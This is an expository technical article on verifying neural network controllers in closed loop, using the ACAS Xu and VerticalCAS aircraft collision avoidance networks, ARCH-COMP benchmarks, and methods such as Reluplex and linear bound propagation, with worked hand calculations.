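# Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers from uncertain starting states, and why open-loop checks miss failures

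## The collision avoidance system and the control loop

Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove that the combination of a controller and the physical system it steers never enters a dangerous state. The proof has to cover a whole range of starting states because nobody knows exactly where the system will start. Such a proof is difficult when the controller is a neural network, a large function that engineers fit to example data, because the examples specify the right output only at the points they contain. Many studies therefore verify only that, for any input in some region, the network's output on a single run meets a condition. This is an open-loop claim because it leaves out how the output changes the next input.

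A common test case for both kinds of claim is a collision avoidance system in which a neural network advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to keep clear of other traffic. The aircraft that receives the advice is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

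### ACAS Xu and its table

Large commercial aircraft already carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems. ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives the turn advisories that the verification literature studies. A 2014 flight test put ACAS Xu on Ikhana, an unmanned NASA aircraft.

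Engineers work out the advice before any flight. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for every possible next state. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions, and also alerts and reversals of direction, so that the system does not send aircraft swerving about for no reason. Dynamic programming then gives each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ a score $Q(s,a)$. In the version that Julian and Kochenderfer set out, all scores start at zero and the computer goes over them repeatedly with the update

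$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The score for turning left now is the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over the states that may follow, of the best score available there. Each score thus contains a forecast of the rest of the encounter.

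This calculation needs a finite list of states, so the engineers lay a grid over the distances, angles, speeds and times and store the scores at every grid point. In flight, the computer looks up the nearest point and picks the action with the best score. It keeps the scores of all the actions, not just the best action, because it has to combine the scores from each encounter into one decision when there are several intruders.

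The problem with the score table is its size. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) gives the original size as hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank the table by a factor of 180, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers taking up over 2 gigabytes. Any modern computer can hold that, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on the old hardware. They thought anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

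In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the score table. The first exploited the table's symmetries and merged its nearly identical parts. The second trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, so that the aircraft would carry only the network's parameters. The network needed about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the table's 600 million entries, and took up 2.4 megabytes. Its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes.

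Part of that accuracy came from how Julian and colleagues scored errors in training. In many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order, but ordinary squared error treats all errors alike. They penalized errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised the others' scores. The network then kept 90 to 94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72 to 74% without the change.

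A 2% disagreement rate across 120 million grid points means that the network and the table disagree at about 2.4 million of them. Many of these may be near-ties where either advisory would do. But although the table's entries incorporate a forecast, the network is only trained to copy those entries point by point, and the training error doesn't measure what happens to the aircraft after a disagreement.

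### Inputs, advisories and the 45 networks

The controller takes seven inputs. The ranges below are the operating conditions that Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took from the networks' training ranges. For the vertical time, the values listed are instead those used to index the networks.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
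| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. Clear of conflict means the system issues no command, and Bak and Tran model it as straight flight. The system takes the previous advisory as an input so that its advice stays consistent from one second to the next.

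A single large network for all seven inputs took 50 times as long to compute as the table lookup. This was too slow, because the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of vertical time. Only one network runs for any given state, which takes slightly less time than the table lookup. Each network takes the five remaining inputs (the distance, the two angles and the two speeds) and outputs five scores.

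The 45 networks that verification researchers use differ slightly from that description. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced them as a verification benchmark, along with an algorithm for proving claims about one run of a network. In that paper, each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total, whereas Julian and colleagues had 45 nodes per layer. Each node computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called a ReLU. The best advisory in these networks has the lowest score, not the highest. *Reluplex* lists the vertical times as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, while Bak and Tran list 50 instead of 40.

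These networks are prototypes. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, they were trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table, and Bak and Tran use the words "early prototype" in their title. A collision found with these networks is therefore not evidence of a fault in certified ACAS Xu equipment, and a proof that they are safe would not show that the equipment is safe.

Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also built two open-source imitations of early versions of the real systems. HorizontalCAS uses 40 smaller networks to give the same five turn advisories, and assumes fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. VerticalCAS has nine networks and nine advisories, eight of which restrict or command a climb or a descent.

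### Once round the loop

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses an encounter between two aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The ownship's sensors detect the intruder from 8,000 feet away, and the controller runs once a second.

Suppose that the intruder appears dead ahead and flies straight at the ownship. The measured distance is 8,000 feet, the angle to the intruder is 0 and its relative heading is 180 degrees. The vertical time is 0 and the previous advisory was clear of conflict, so the controller selects the network for that combination, passes it the five numbers and gets five scores back. Say that strong left has the best one. The ownship now turns left at 3 degrees per second for one second, while both aircraft move. For a speed $v$ and a constant turn rate $u$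 in radians per second, the ownship ends up

$$v\,\frac{\sin u}{u} \text{ forward} \quad\text{and}\quad v\,\frac{1-\cos u}{u} \text{ to the side,}$$

which comes to about 700 feet forward and 18 feet to the left.

When the sensors measure again, the distance is down to about 6,700 feet. The intruder is roughly 3 degrees to the right of the nose, its relative heading is 177 degrees, and the previous advisory is strong left. The advisory has changed both angles in the next input and which of the 45 networks will receive that input.

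If neither aircraft turned, they would be 18 feet apart in under six seconds, far below the 500-foot limit, so the controller gets about six decisions. A strong left turn held for all six seconds moves the ownship about 650 feet off its original track, while a left turn that becomes a right turn halfway through moves it much less. The outcome depends on the sequence of advisories, and each advisory depends on the geometry that the earlier ones produced.

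Researchers time the loop differently. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the controller may take up to a second to compute a command, which takes effect only at the next tick. Bak and Tran apply the command immediately. The difference matters because, at the closing speed in this example, the two aircraft cover 1,300 feet in that second.

The loop in these studies is also simpler than the one the designers intended. ACAS Xu allows for imperfect sensors by keeping a set of weighted estimates of the true state and choosing the advisory with the best weighted score. Julian and colleagues also adjust the scores after the network has run, for instance to stop the system from ending a strong turn too early. Bak and Tran assume perfect measurements and take the command directly from the network.

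### From one trajectory to all of them

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the *plant*. In the encounter above, the plant is both aircraft, since the intruder's motion matters as much as the ownship's. The *state* is the list of numbers that determines what happens next. In Clavière and colleagues' model, it contains the intruder's relative position and heading, the two speeds and the current turn command. Two encounters with identical geometry but different previous advisories are in different states, because different networks will handle them.

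Under *sample-and-hold* control, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and keeps its command constant in between. The interval here is one second, so a strong left turn continues for the full second even if the intruder crosses in front of the ownship after 0.2 seconds.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state, such as a head-on encounter from first detection until the aircraft have passed each other. Bak and Tran call it a path, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues call it a behaviour in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). If the intruder flies straight and the controller has no randomness, each starting state has exactly one trajectory, which a laptop can compute quickly. Verification is hard because the intruder may appear anywhere on the 8,000-foot circle, on any heading that takes it inside,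 so there are infinitely many trajectories.

Methods that aim to prove safety work with sets of states. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time, starting from any permitted state. For the ownship's controller at ten seconds, it includes every position and heading the intruder could have by then, wherever on the circle it entered. The system is safe if the reachable set never overlaps the 500-foot zone.

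The exact reachable set usually takes too much computation to find, so verification uses an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small cells and determine which advisories the network can give somewhere in each cell. If one corner of a cell gets "weak left" and another gets "strong right", they let the ownship follow either advisory from every point in the cell, which adds movements that would not occur in a real encounter. If the over-approximation misses the collision zone, the true set does too, but if it touches the zone, the aircraft may or may not be in danger.

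A method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, given its model. If a sound method verifies that no encounter starting from the 8,000-foot circle ends in a near mid-air collision, then none will, as long as real aircraft fly as modeled. The guarantee does not cover an intruder that turns when it was modeled as flying straight.

A *counterexample* is a specific starting state whose trajectory violates the property. In the aircraft case, it is one set of values for distance, angles, speeds and vertical time. Anyone can simulate the encounter from those values and see the separation fall below 500 feet, so a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for counterexamples falsification. If the search finds none, the system may still be unsafe.

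A method is *complete* if it always ends in either a proof or a real counterexample. On the 8,000-foot circle, it would either prove every encounter safe or produce a specific one that reaches the collision zone. Clavière and colleagues instead call a method complete if the errors it reports are always real, but a method could meet that standard by returning no answer for every hard case. *Reluplex* uses a more useful definition, under which there must always be a proof or a violating input that the method can reach. Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method is sound but not complete, because its enlarged set can reach the collision zone even when no actual encounter does.

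## How a closed-loop safety property is written

Anyone who wants to prove that a control loop is safe first has to write down exactly what it must avoid, from which starting states, and for how long. The *initial set* $X_0$ contains the states in which the system may start. The *unsafe set* $U$ contains the states it must never enter, such as those with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart. The *horizon* $T$ is the length of time, or the number of control steps, that the property covers. Finally, a set $W$ contains everything that the pilot, the intruder and outside disturbances may do. The closed-loop safety property is then

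$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w \in W,\ \forall t \in [0,T]:\quad x(t;\,x_0,w) \notin U$$

where $x(t;\,x_0,w)$ is the state at time $t$ if the system starts at $x_0$ and everything outside the controller behaves as $w$. In words, every trajectory from every starting state must stay out of the unsafe set until the horizon, whatever the pilot and the intruder do within their limits. The network has no symbol of its own in the formula, but it is part of $x$, because each state depends on the advisories that came before it.

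A single counterexample refutes the property. When the pilot has choices, a counterexample consists of a starting state and a sequence of pilot choices that leads from there into the unsafe set. Replaying the same starting state with different choices may not reach the unsafe set.

### Every behaviour, up to a time limit

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) defines safety for systems that move in steps. In its model, each action has a finite set of possible next states, so a single starting state leads to a tree of paths. The system is safe up to step $k$ if every path from every initial state stays in safe states for the first $k$ steps.

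The limit $k$ matters because without one, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system will ever reach a given condition. The proof builds a system whose state contains two real numbers, which encode the tape of a Turing machine (an idealised computer) to the left and right of its reading head. Each control step carries out one step of the computation. The system reaches the "accept" state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for all programs. The problem is undecidable even with one starting state and no branching. With a fixed number of steps it becomes decidable, though it can still take an enormous amount of computation.

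The choice of $W$ can decide whether a safety proof succeeds. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, analysed a version of VerticalCAS, their climb-and-descend imitation of ACAS X, in which the intruder flies level. Under "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to $g/8$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Under an ordinary climb or descend advisory, the pilot accelerates in the advised direction at between $g/4$ and $g/3$. With these limits, they proved that no near mid-air collision can happen if the system starts 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, at any altitude and climb rate in its range. When they let the pilot accelerate at up to $g/2$, the over-approximated reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed.

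Pilots also take time to respond, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a pilot may even be accelerating the wrong way when an advisory arrives. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds, so the state had to include recent advisories as well as the geometry. The proof failed again, and they described how a collision could happen. In their example, the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing. Once the ownship is above the intruder, the system reverses and advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the old advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. A rule against reversing more than once per encounter restored the proof.

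Requiring safety under every disturbance is much stricter than requiring it under typical ones. The same paper includes a toy problem where an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one of them. The controller pushes the car with a force of −1, 0 or 1, and a disturbance of size up to $w$ is added at each step. Across 10,000 simulations with random disturbances, the longest time the car took did not depend on $w$, because the disturbances averaged out. When the disturbance always opposed the controller, the car was sure to arrive only for $w$ below 0.5. The proof covered $w$ only up to 0.25, and part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.5 comes from the over-approximation.

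The intruder's motion also belongs in $W$. The intruder flies level in the version above, but its vertical acceleration varies in the later VerticalCAS of Julian and Kochenderfer. The networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) take its climb rate as an extra input. Results for one version of VerticalCAS therefore don't apply to another.

### Avoiding, reaching and staying

The formula above is an *avoid* property. A robot that has to drive round an obstacle could satisfy it by never moving, so many control problems also need a *reach* property: from every starting state, the system must enter a goal set $G$ at some time before the horizon. In symbols,

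$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w \in W,\ \exists t \le T:\quad x(t;\,x_0,w) \in G.$$

A *reach-and-stay* property additionally requires the system to remain in $G$ from then on, up to the horizon.

All of these appear in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural network controllers, with four tools and twelve problems. In one avoid property, a car follows another that brakes suddenly, and for five seconds the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, so a gap that is safe at one speed can be unsafe at a higher one. A reach property requires a simple model of a car to arrive in a small target region within ten seconds. A reach-and-stay property requires a quadrotor to get to an altitude between 0.94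 and 1.06 and remain there. The robot with the obstacle has to avoid it for six seconds and be in its goal region at the end.

An over-approximation of the reachable states proves an avoid property if it doesn't intersect the unsafe set. To prove a reach property, the whole over-approximation can be shown to lie inside the goal at a single moment. If it only overlaps the goal, the proof fails because some trajectories may still be outside. This test is stricter than the formula, which allows different trajectories to arrive at different times.

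### The ACAS Xu problem

Bak and Tran write the safety of the ACAS Xu networks as an avoid property. The initial set contains every state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the range where the system gives advice. A state is unsafe if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and the time until loss of vertical separation is zero. Each aircraft flies at a constant speed, which can be any speed in the networks' operating ranges. They also assume that the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out each advisory immediately and exactly.

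The set $W$ therefore contains only one behaviour, and all the uncertainty is in the starting state. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, the vertical time stays at zero and the controller uses only the five networks for that value. Otherwise the vertical time falls by one each second, and the controller moves through the other networks as it falls. Bak and Tran set no time horizon, so an unsafe path may have any finite number of steps. One of the collisions they found takes 159 seconds.

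They acknowledge that many of these assumptions are strong, since real intruders manoeuvre and real sensors have noise, but argue that the system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A rough calculation supports this for the hardest head-on case. If the ownship flies at its minimum of 100 ft/s and the intruder comes straight at it at its maximum of 1,200 ft/s, they take about 47 seconds to close the 60,760 feet between them. A strong turn takes the ownship through 90 degrees in 30 seconds and puts it about 1,900 feet to the side of its original track, when it needs only 500. A collision in such an encounter would therefore be a failure of the advice.

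Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, divide the problem into eight properties of increasing breadth, because they thought the full problem was out of reach for the tools of the time. Each property lets some of the starting values vary and fixes the rest. The intruder starts in a ring between 60,760 and 63,160 feet from the ownship. The ring is 2,400 feet wide because the distance between the two aircraft can shrink by at most that much in one second. An intruder coming from further out must therefore be in the ring at one of the one-second time steps before it enters the system's range, so checking starts in the ring also covers starts from any distance beyond it.

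They also ran a million random simulations of each property. The table gives the number of collisions when both aircraft are at the same altitude.

| Property | Starting values that vary | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | intruder's position | 2,333 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 |
| T4 | intruder's position and heading | 687 |
| T5 | intruder's position and speed | 258 |
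| T6 | both speeds, intruder's heading | 22 |
| T7 | intruder's position, both speeds | 4 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 |

The narrower properties have more collisions partly because their fixed values often combine a slow ownship with a fast intruder. In T1, for example, the ownship flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 1,019 ft/s. Each property is a claim about every starting state it covers, so a single collision makes it false. All eight are false, including T7, which had only four collisions compared with nearly 6,000 for T2. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, six of the eight properties had no collisions in a million runs, which neither proves nor refutes them.

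Sheikhi and Bak also propose ways to enlarge $W$. The intruder could turn, either at a constant rate or with a new choice every second. Measured positions could be off by 100 feet, and each command could take effect up to a quarter of a second late. Weak turns could vary between 1.3 and 1.7 degrees per second, and strong turns between 2.8 and 3.2. Aircraft could change speed by up to 5 ft/s each second. When Sheikhi and Bak simulated an intruder that turns constantly, collisions in T8 rose from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn.

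Enlarging $W$ can also make the property impossible to satisfy. As Sheikhi and Bak point out, an intruder that is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it will catch it whatever the controller does. A useful property has to exclude such behaviour, so a proof of it does not cover an intruder that behaves that way.

### Collisions between the ticks

The general formula covers every moment up to the horizon, but Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, when the controller runs. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, they close at 2,400 ft/s, and the intruder crosses the collision zone, a circle with a 500-foot radius, in 0.42 seconds. It can be 1,200 feet in front of the ownship at one check and 1,200 feet behind it at the next. If the timing is random, the checks miss more than half of these direct hits. Off-centre crossings are easier to miss because they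 are shorter. At the same speed, an intruder that passes 400 feet to the side is in the zone for only a quarter of a second.

This affects proofs more than counterexamples. If the aircraft are 400 feet apart at a check, they are in a near mid-air collision, so the once-a-second model produces no false collisions of this kind. But a proof in that model means only that the aircraft are never too close at whole seconds.

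Bak and Tran mention a standard remedy, which is to enlarge the starting set enough to cover the motion between checks. Enlarging the unsafe set would also work. If the intruder passes within 500 feet of the ownship while covering 2,400 feet between two checks, then it must be within

$$\sqrt{500^2 + 1200^2} = 1300 \text{ feet}$$

at one of them, plus a few feet for the curve of the ownship's turn. A proof that the distance at every check exceeds that amount would rule out collisions in between. But it would be harder to obtain, because harmless encounters that pass at 1,200 feet would now count as violations.

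Whether the controller updates at intervals or continuously can also change the verdict. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a network applies torque to bring a pendulum upright above its pivot. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. It has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. Under sample-and-hold, the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds, and three tools prove the property with these updates. A fourth tool, immrax, can only handle a network that updates the torque continuously, and the property fails in that model. Sasaki and colleagues report that a pendulum starting at the largest angle and speed is still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds.

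The sampled and continuous cases use the same network and pendulum. From the failing start, the pendulum must move back by 0.175 radians in half a second despite initially moving the wrong way, which takes an average acceleration of about 2.2 radians per second squared. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the continuous controller reduces its torque as soon as the pendulum starts to return, while the sampled controller keeps applying the older, stronger torque for a little longer. Manzanas Lopez et al. treat continuous feedback as a different verification problem in *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS*, the competition's 2025 report. The sampled result is the relevant one for controllers on digital computers because they operate in discrete time steps.

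### The VerticalCAS benchmark by hand

The VerticalCAS problem in ARCH-COMP is small enough to check with a calculator. The ownship starts between 129 and 133 feet above an intruder in level flight and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The aircraft will meet horizontally in 25 seconds, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The safety property requires the ownship to be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps.

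The specification requires this to hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose. The choices are $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$ for an ordinary climb advisory, and only $g/3$ for a strengthened climb. Three choices at each of ten steps make up to 59,049 sequences. Some tools can't handle all of these efficiently, so the competition also allows a fixed rule for choosing the acceleration. Under "middle" the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and under "worst" the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

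Suppose that the network immediately gives some kind of climb advice, which may be "do not descend", and keeps giving it. This is an assumption, since the published verdicts don't include the advisories. If the ownship starts 131 feet above the intruder and descends at $d$ ft/s, and the pilot accelerates upwards at $a$, the separation after $k$ seconds is

$$s_k = 131 - kd + \tfrac{1}{2}ak^2$$

for as long as the ownship is still descending. With $g = 32.2$ ft/s², the weakest climb is 8.05 ft/s², the middle one 9.39 and the strongest 10.73.

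In the descent at 22.5 ft/s, the middle acceleration gives a separation of 113.2 feet after one second, 104.8 after two and 105.8 after three, by which time the ownship is climbing. The weakest acceleration gives 112.5, 102.1 and 99.7 feet, so the ownship enters the forbidden band by about three inches. If it had started 133 feet above, it would have stayed out, at 101.7 feet. The table gives the smallest separation at any step for each of the four descents, and the verdicts Sasaki and colleagues report.

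| Descent (ft/s) | "Middle" verdict | Closest, middle climb (ft) | "Worst" verdict | Closest, weakest climb (ft) | Closest, strongest climb (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | 110.8 | safe | 108.1 | 113.5 |
| 22.5 | safe | 104.8 | unsafe | 99.7 | 107.5 |
| 25.5 | unsafe | 96.8 | unsafe | 90.7 | 101.5 |
| 28.5 | unsafe | 87.8 | unsafe | 81.4 | 93.8 |

The hand calculation agrees with all eight verdicts, and the safe verdicts still hold if the ownship starts only 129 feet above. Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, produced all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach produced the same verdicts for the four "middle" cases. A fifth tool, NNV, had produced the same eight verdicts the year before.

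At 22.5 ft/s, a difference of 1.3 ft/s² in how hard the pilot pulls up changes the verdict. The specification covers every permitted acceleration, so the property is false at this descent rate, and the "middle" result shows only that one kind of pilot would be safe. The "safe" verdict at 19.5 ft/s under "worst" is also slightly weaker than the specification. Picking the most dangerous acceleration at each step may not be the most dangerous policy over ten steps, because a different choice now could change the network's later advice. If the network keeps advising a climb, as assumed here, the weakest climb is the worst case.

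### Violations that no advice could prevent

At 28.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb leaves the ownship only 93.8 feet above the intruder, and starting at 133 feet adds only two feet. To climb far enough, the pilot would have to accelerate at about $0.4g$, but the model allows at most $g/3$. Continuing the descent doesn't help either, because the ownship would have to cross a band 200 feet deep between two checks, and its maximum vertical speed is about 42 ft/s. No advisory can satisfy the property from this start, so the violation doesn't show a flaw in the network. A test that starts at 25 seconds also can't show whether the network would have kept the ownship out of this position.

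The same is narrowly true at 25.5 ft/s. An immediate strengthened climb works from 131 feet but falls half a foot short from 129 feet. Because the property has to hold for every state in the initial set, no controller could satisfy it.

The network could have avoided the violation at 22.5 ft/s by advising an ordinary climb for the first second and a strengthened climb from then on. Even if the pilot responded with the weakest acceleration during that first second, the ownship would have stayed at least 101 feet above the intruder from every start in the set, and the tools would not have found a violation.

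But the designers had no reason to train the network to do this. The ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, so none of these violations is a near mid-air collision, which requires horizontal closeness too. In the original VerticalCAS paper, Julian and Kochenderfer require vertical separation only when the horizontal countdown reaches zero. Their reward penalises closeness only at that moment, and it also penalises strengthening an advisory. The benchmark does not distinguish between two possible outcomes in the worst of the eight cases. If the ownship pulls up at $g/4$ and then keeps climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it passes about 580 feet above the intruder. (Sasaki and colleagues give the advised rates in feet per second, but the original paper uses feet per minute, and 1,500 ft/s would be faster than sound.) If the network only ever advises "do not descend",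 the ownship levels off about 80 feet above the intruder and a near mid-air collision follows.

One way to distinguish unavoidable collisions from those caused by bad advice is to check at each moment whether better advice was still available. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, call an advisory "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision afterwards by switching to the strongest climb or descent. An advisory to climb towards an intruder may be safeable if there is still time to reverse. The controller is at fault if it gives an unsafeable advisory in a state where a safeable one exists. If it never does, the ownship will always avoid an intruder that starts in the safeable region.

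They excluded states with no safeable advisory from the search. These states had also caused trouble when they computed the advice. When a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the optimal policy tends to choose "clear of conflict", because an alert would add a penalty without preventing the collision. So when less than six seconds remained before the meeting, they had the system use the advice for six seconds.

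Each query searches a small region of inputs for any that would make the network give an unsafeable advisory. The search only has to consider one run of the network at a time, because the safeable regions already account for how the aircraft can move afterwards. Across nine VerticalCAS networks, 42,032 queries found 3,957 counterexamples. In most of them, the network gave "clear of conflict" although a safeable advisory existed. Among advisories that followed "clear of conflict", counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft would meet. Some counterexamples may be false alarms, because the calculation slightly enlarges the unsafeable regions to give them straight edges and assumes that the aircraft may never separate horizontally again once they have met.

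## Proofs about a single execution of the network

The VerticalCAS queries checked open-loop properties, which have the form

$$\forall x \in R:\quad f(x) \in C$$

where $R$ is a region of inputs, $f(x)$ is the list of scores that the network computes from the input $x$, and $C$ contains the acceptable lists of scores. For an ACAS Xu network, $R$ might contain every input in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. $C$ would then contain every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the best.

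A verifier looks for an input in $R$ whose output lies outside $C$. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. This is weaker than a closed-loop counterexample, because it shows only that the network would give the wrong advice for one input, which may never occur in flight.

### Splitting into cases

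If the network had no ReLUs, its output would be a linear function of its input, and standard software could check the property almost instantly. Each ReLU is either active, when it passes on its weighted sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear again. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

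*Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof builds logical formulas out of ReLUs. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c)$ equals 1 when at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is true, and 0 when none is. A network can combine these expressions to encode any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of such three-part conditions can all be true at once. A fast verification method for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

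A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = A - 2B.$$

The property is that the output $y$ never exceeds 0.6. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states:

| A | B | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | $x$ | 0.5 |
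| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | $1 - x$ | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds.

The Reluplex algorithm of 2017 avoids most of these cases by splitting only when necessary. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function while it searches for a violation.

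In the small network, a search for an output above 0.6 might first set $A$ to 0.6, which requires $x = 0.6$. But then $B$ must be 0.1, and the output drops to 0.4. Raising $A$ to 0.8 to make up the difference requires $x = 0.8$, which makes $B$ 0.3 and lowers the output to 0.2. Since these repairs keep failing, the algorithm splits on $B$. If $B$ is inactive, $x$ is at most 0.5, so $A$ and the output are also at most 0.5. If $B$ is active, $x$ is at least 0.5, so $A$ must also be active and the output is $1 - x$, which is at most 0.5. These two cases rule out an output above 0.6 without a split on $A$.

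On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the states of all the others. Reluplex also solved all eight simple properties in a comparison that allowed four hours for each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two.

### Bounding the output

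Most of today's leading verifiers start from bounds on the output instead. The crudest way to get them is to compute the range of each node separately. In the small network, $A$ lies between 0 and 1 and $B$ between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at most 1. That bound is too high to prove the property. The output could reach 1 only if $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, which is impossible because $A$ is 1 only when $x$ is 1, and $B$ is then 0.5. Treating the nodes separately ignores that both depend on the same $x$.

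Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the value $z$ going into the ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An upper bound on the output needs the upper line for $A$ and the lower line for $B$, because $B$ is subtracted:

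$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha\,(x - 0.5).$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every input. No other slope gives a tighter bound. The result is still inconclusive because 0.75 is above 0.6.

*Branch-and-bound* deals with this by cutting the input region into pieces and bounding the output on each piece. For $x$ between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are inactive and the output is 0. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $A$ equals $x$ exactly, and a slope of 0.5 for $B$ gives a bound of $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof. Smaller pieces help because the lines fit more closely and more ReLUs stay in one state throughout each piece.

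*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier applies these ideas to large networks. The verifier starts from the output and substitutes the lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

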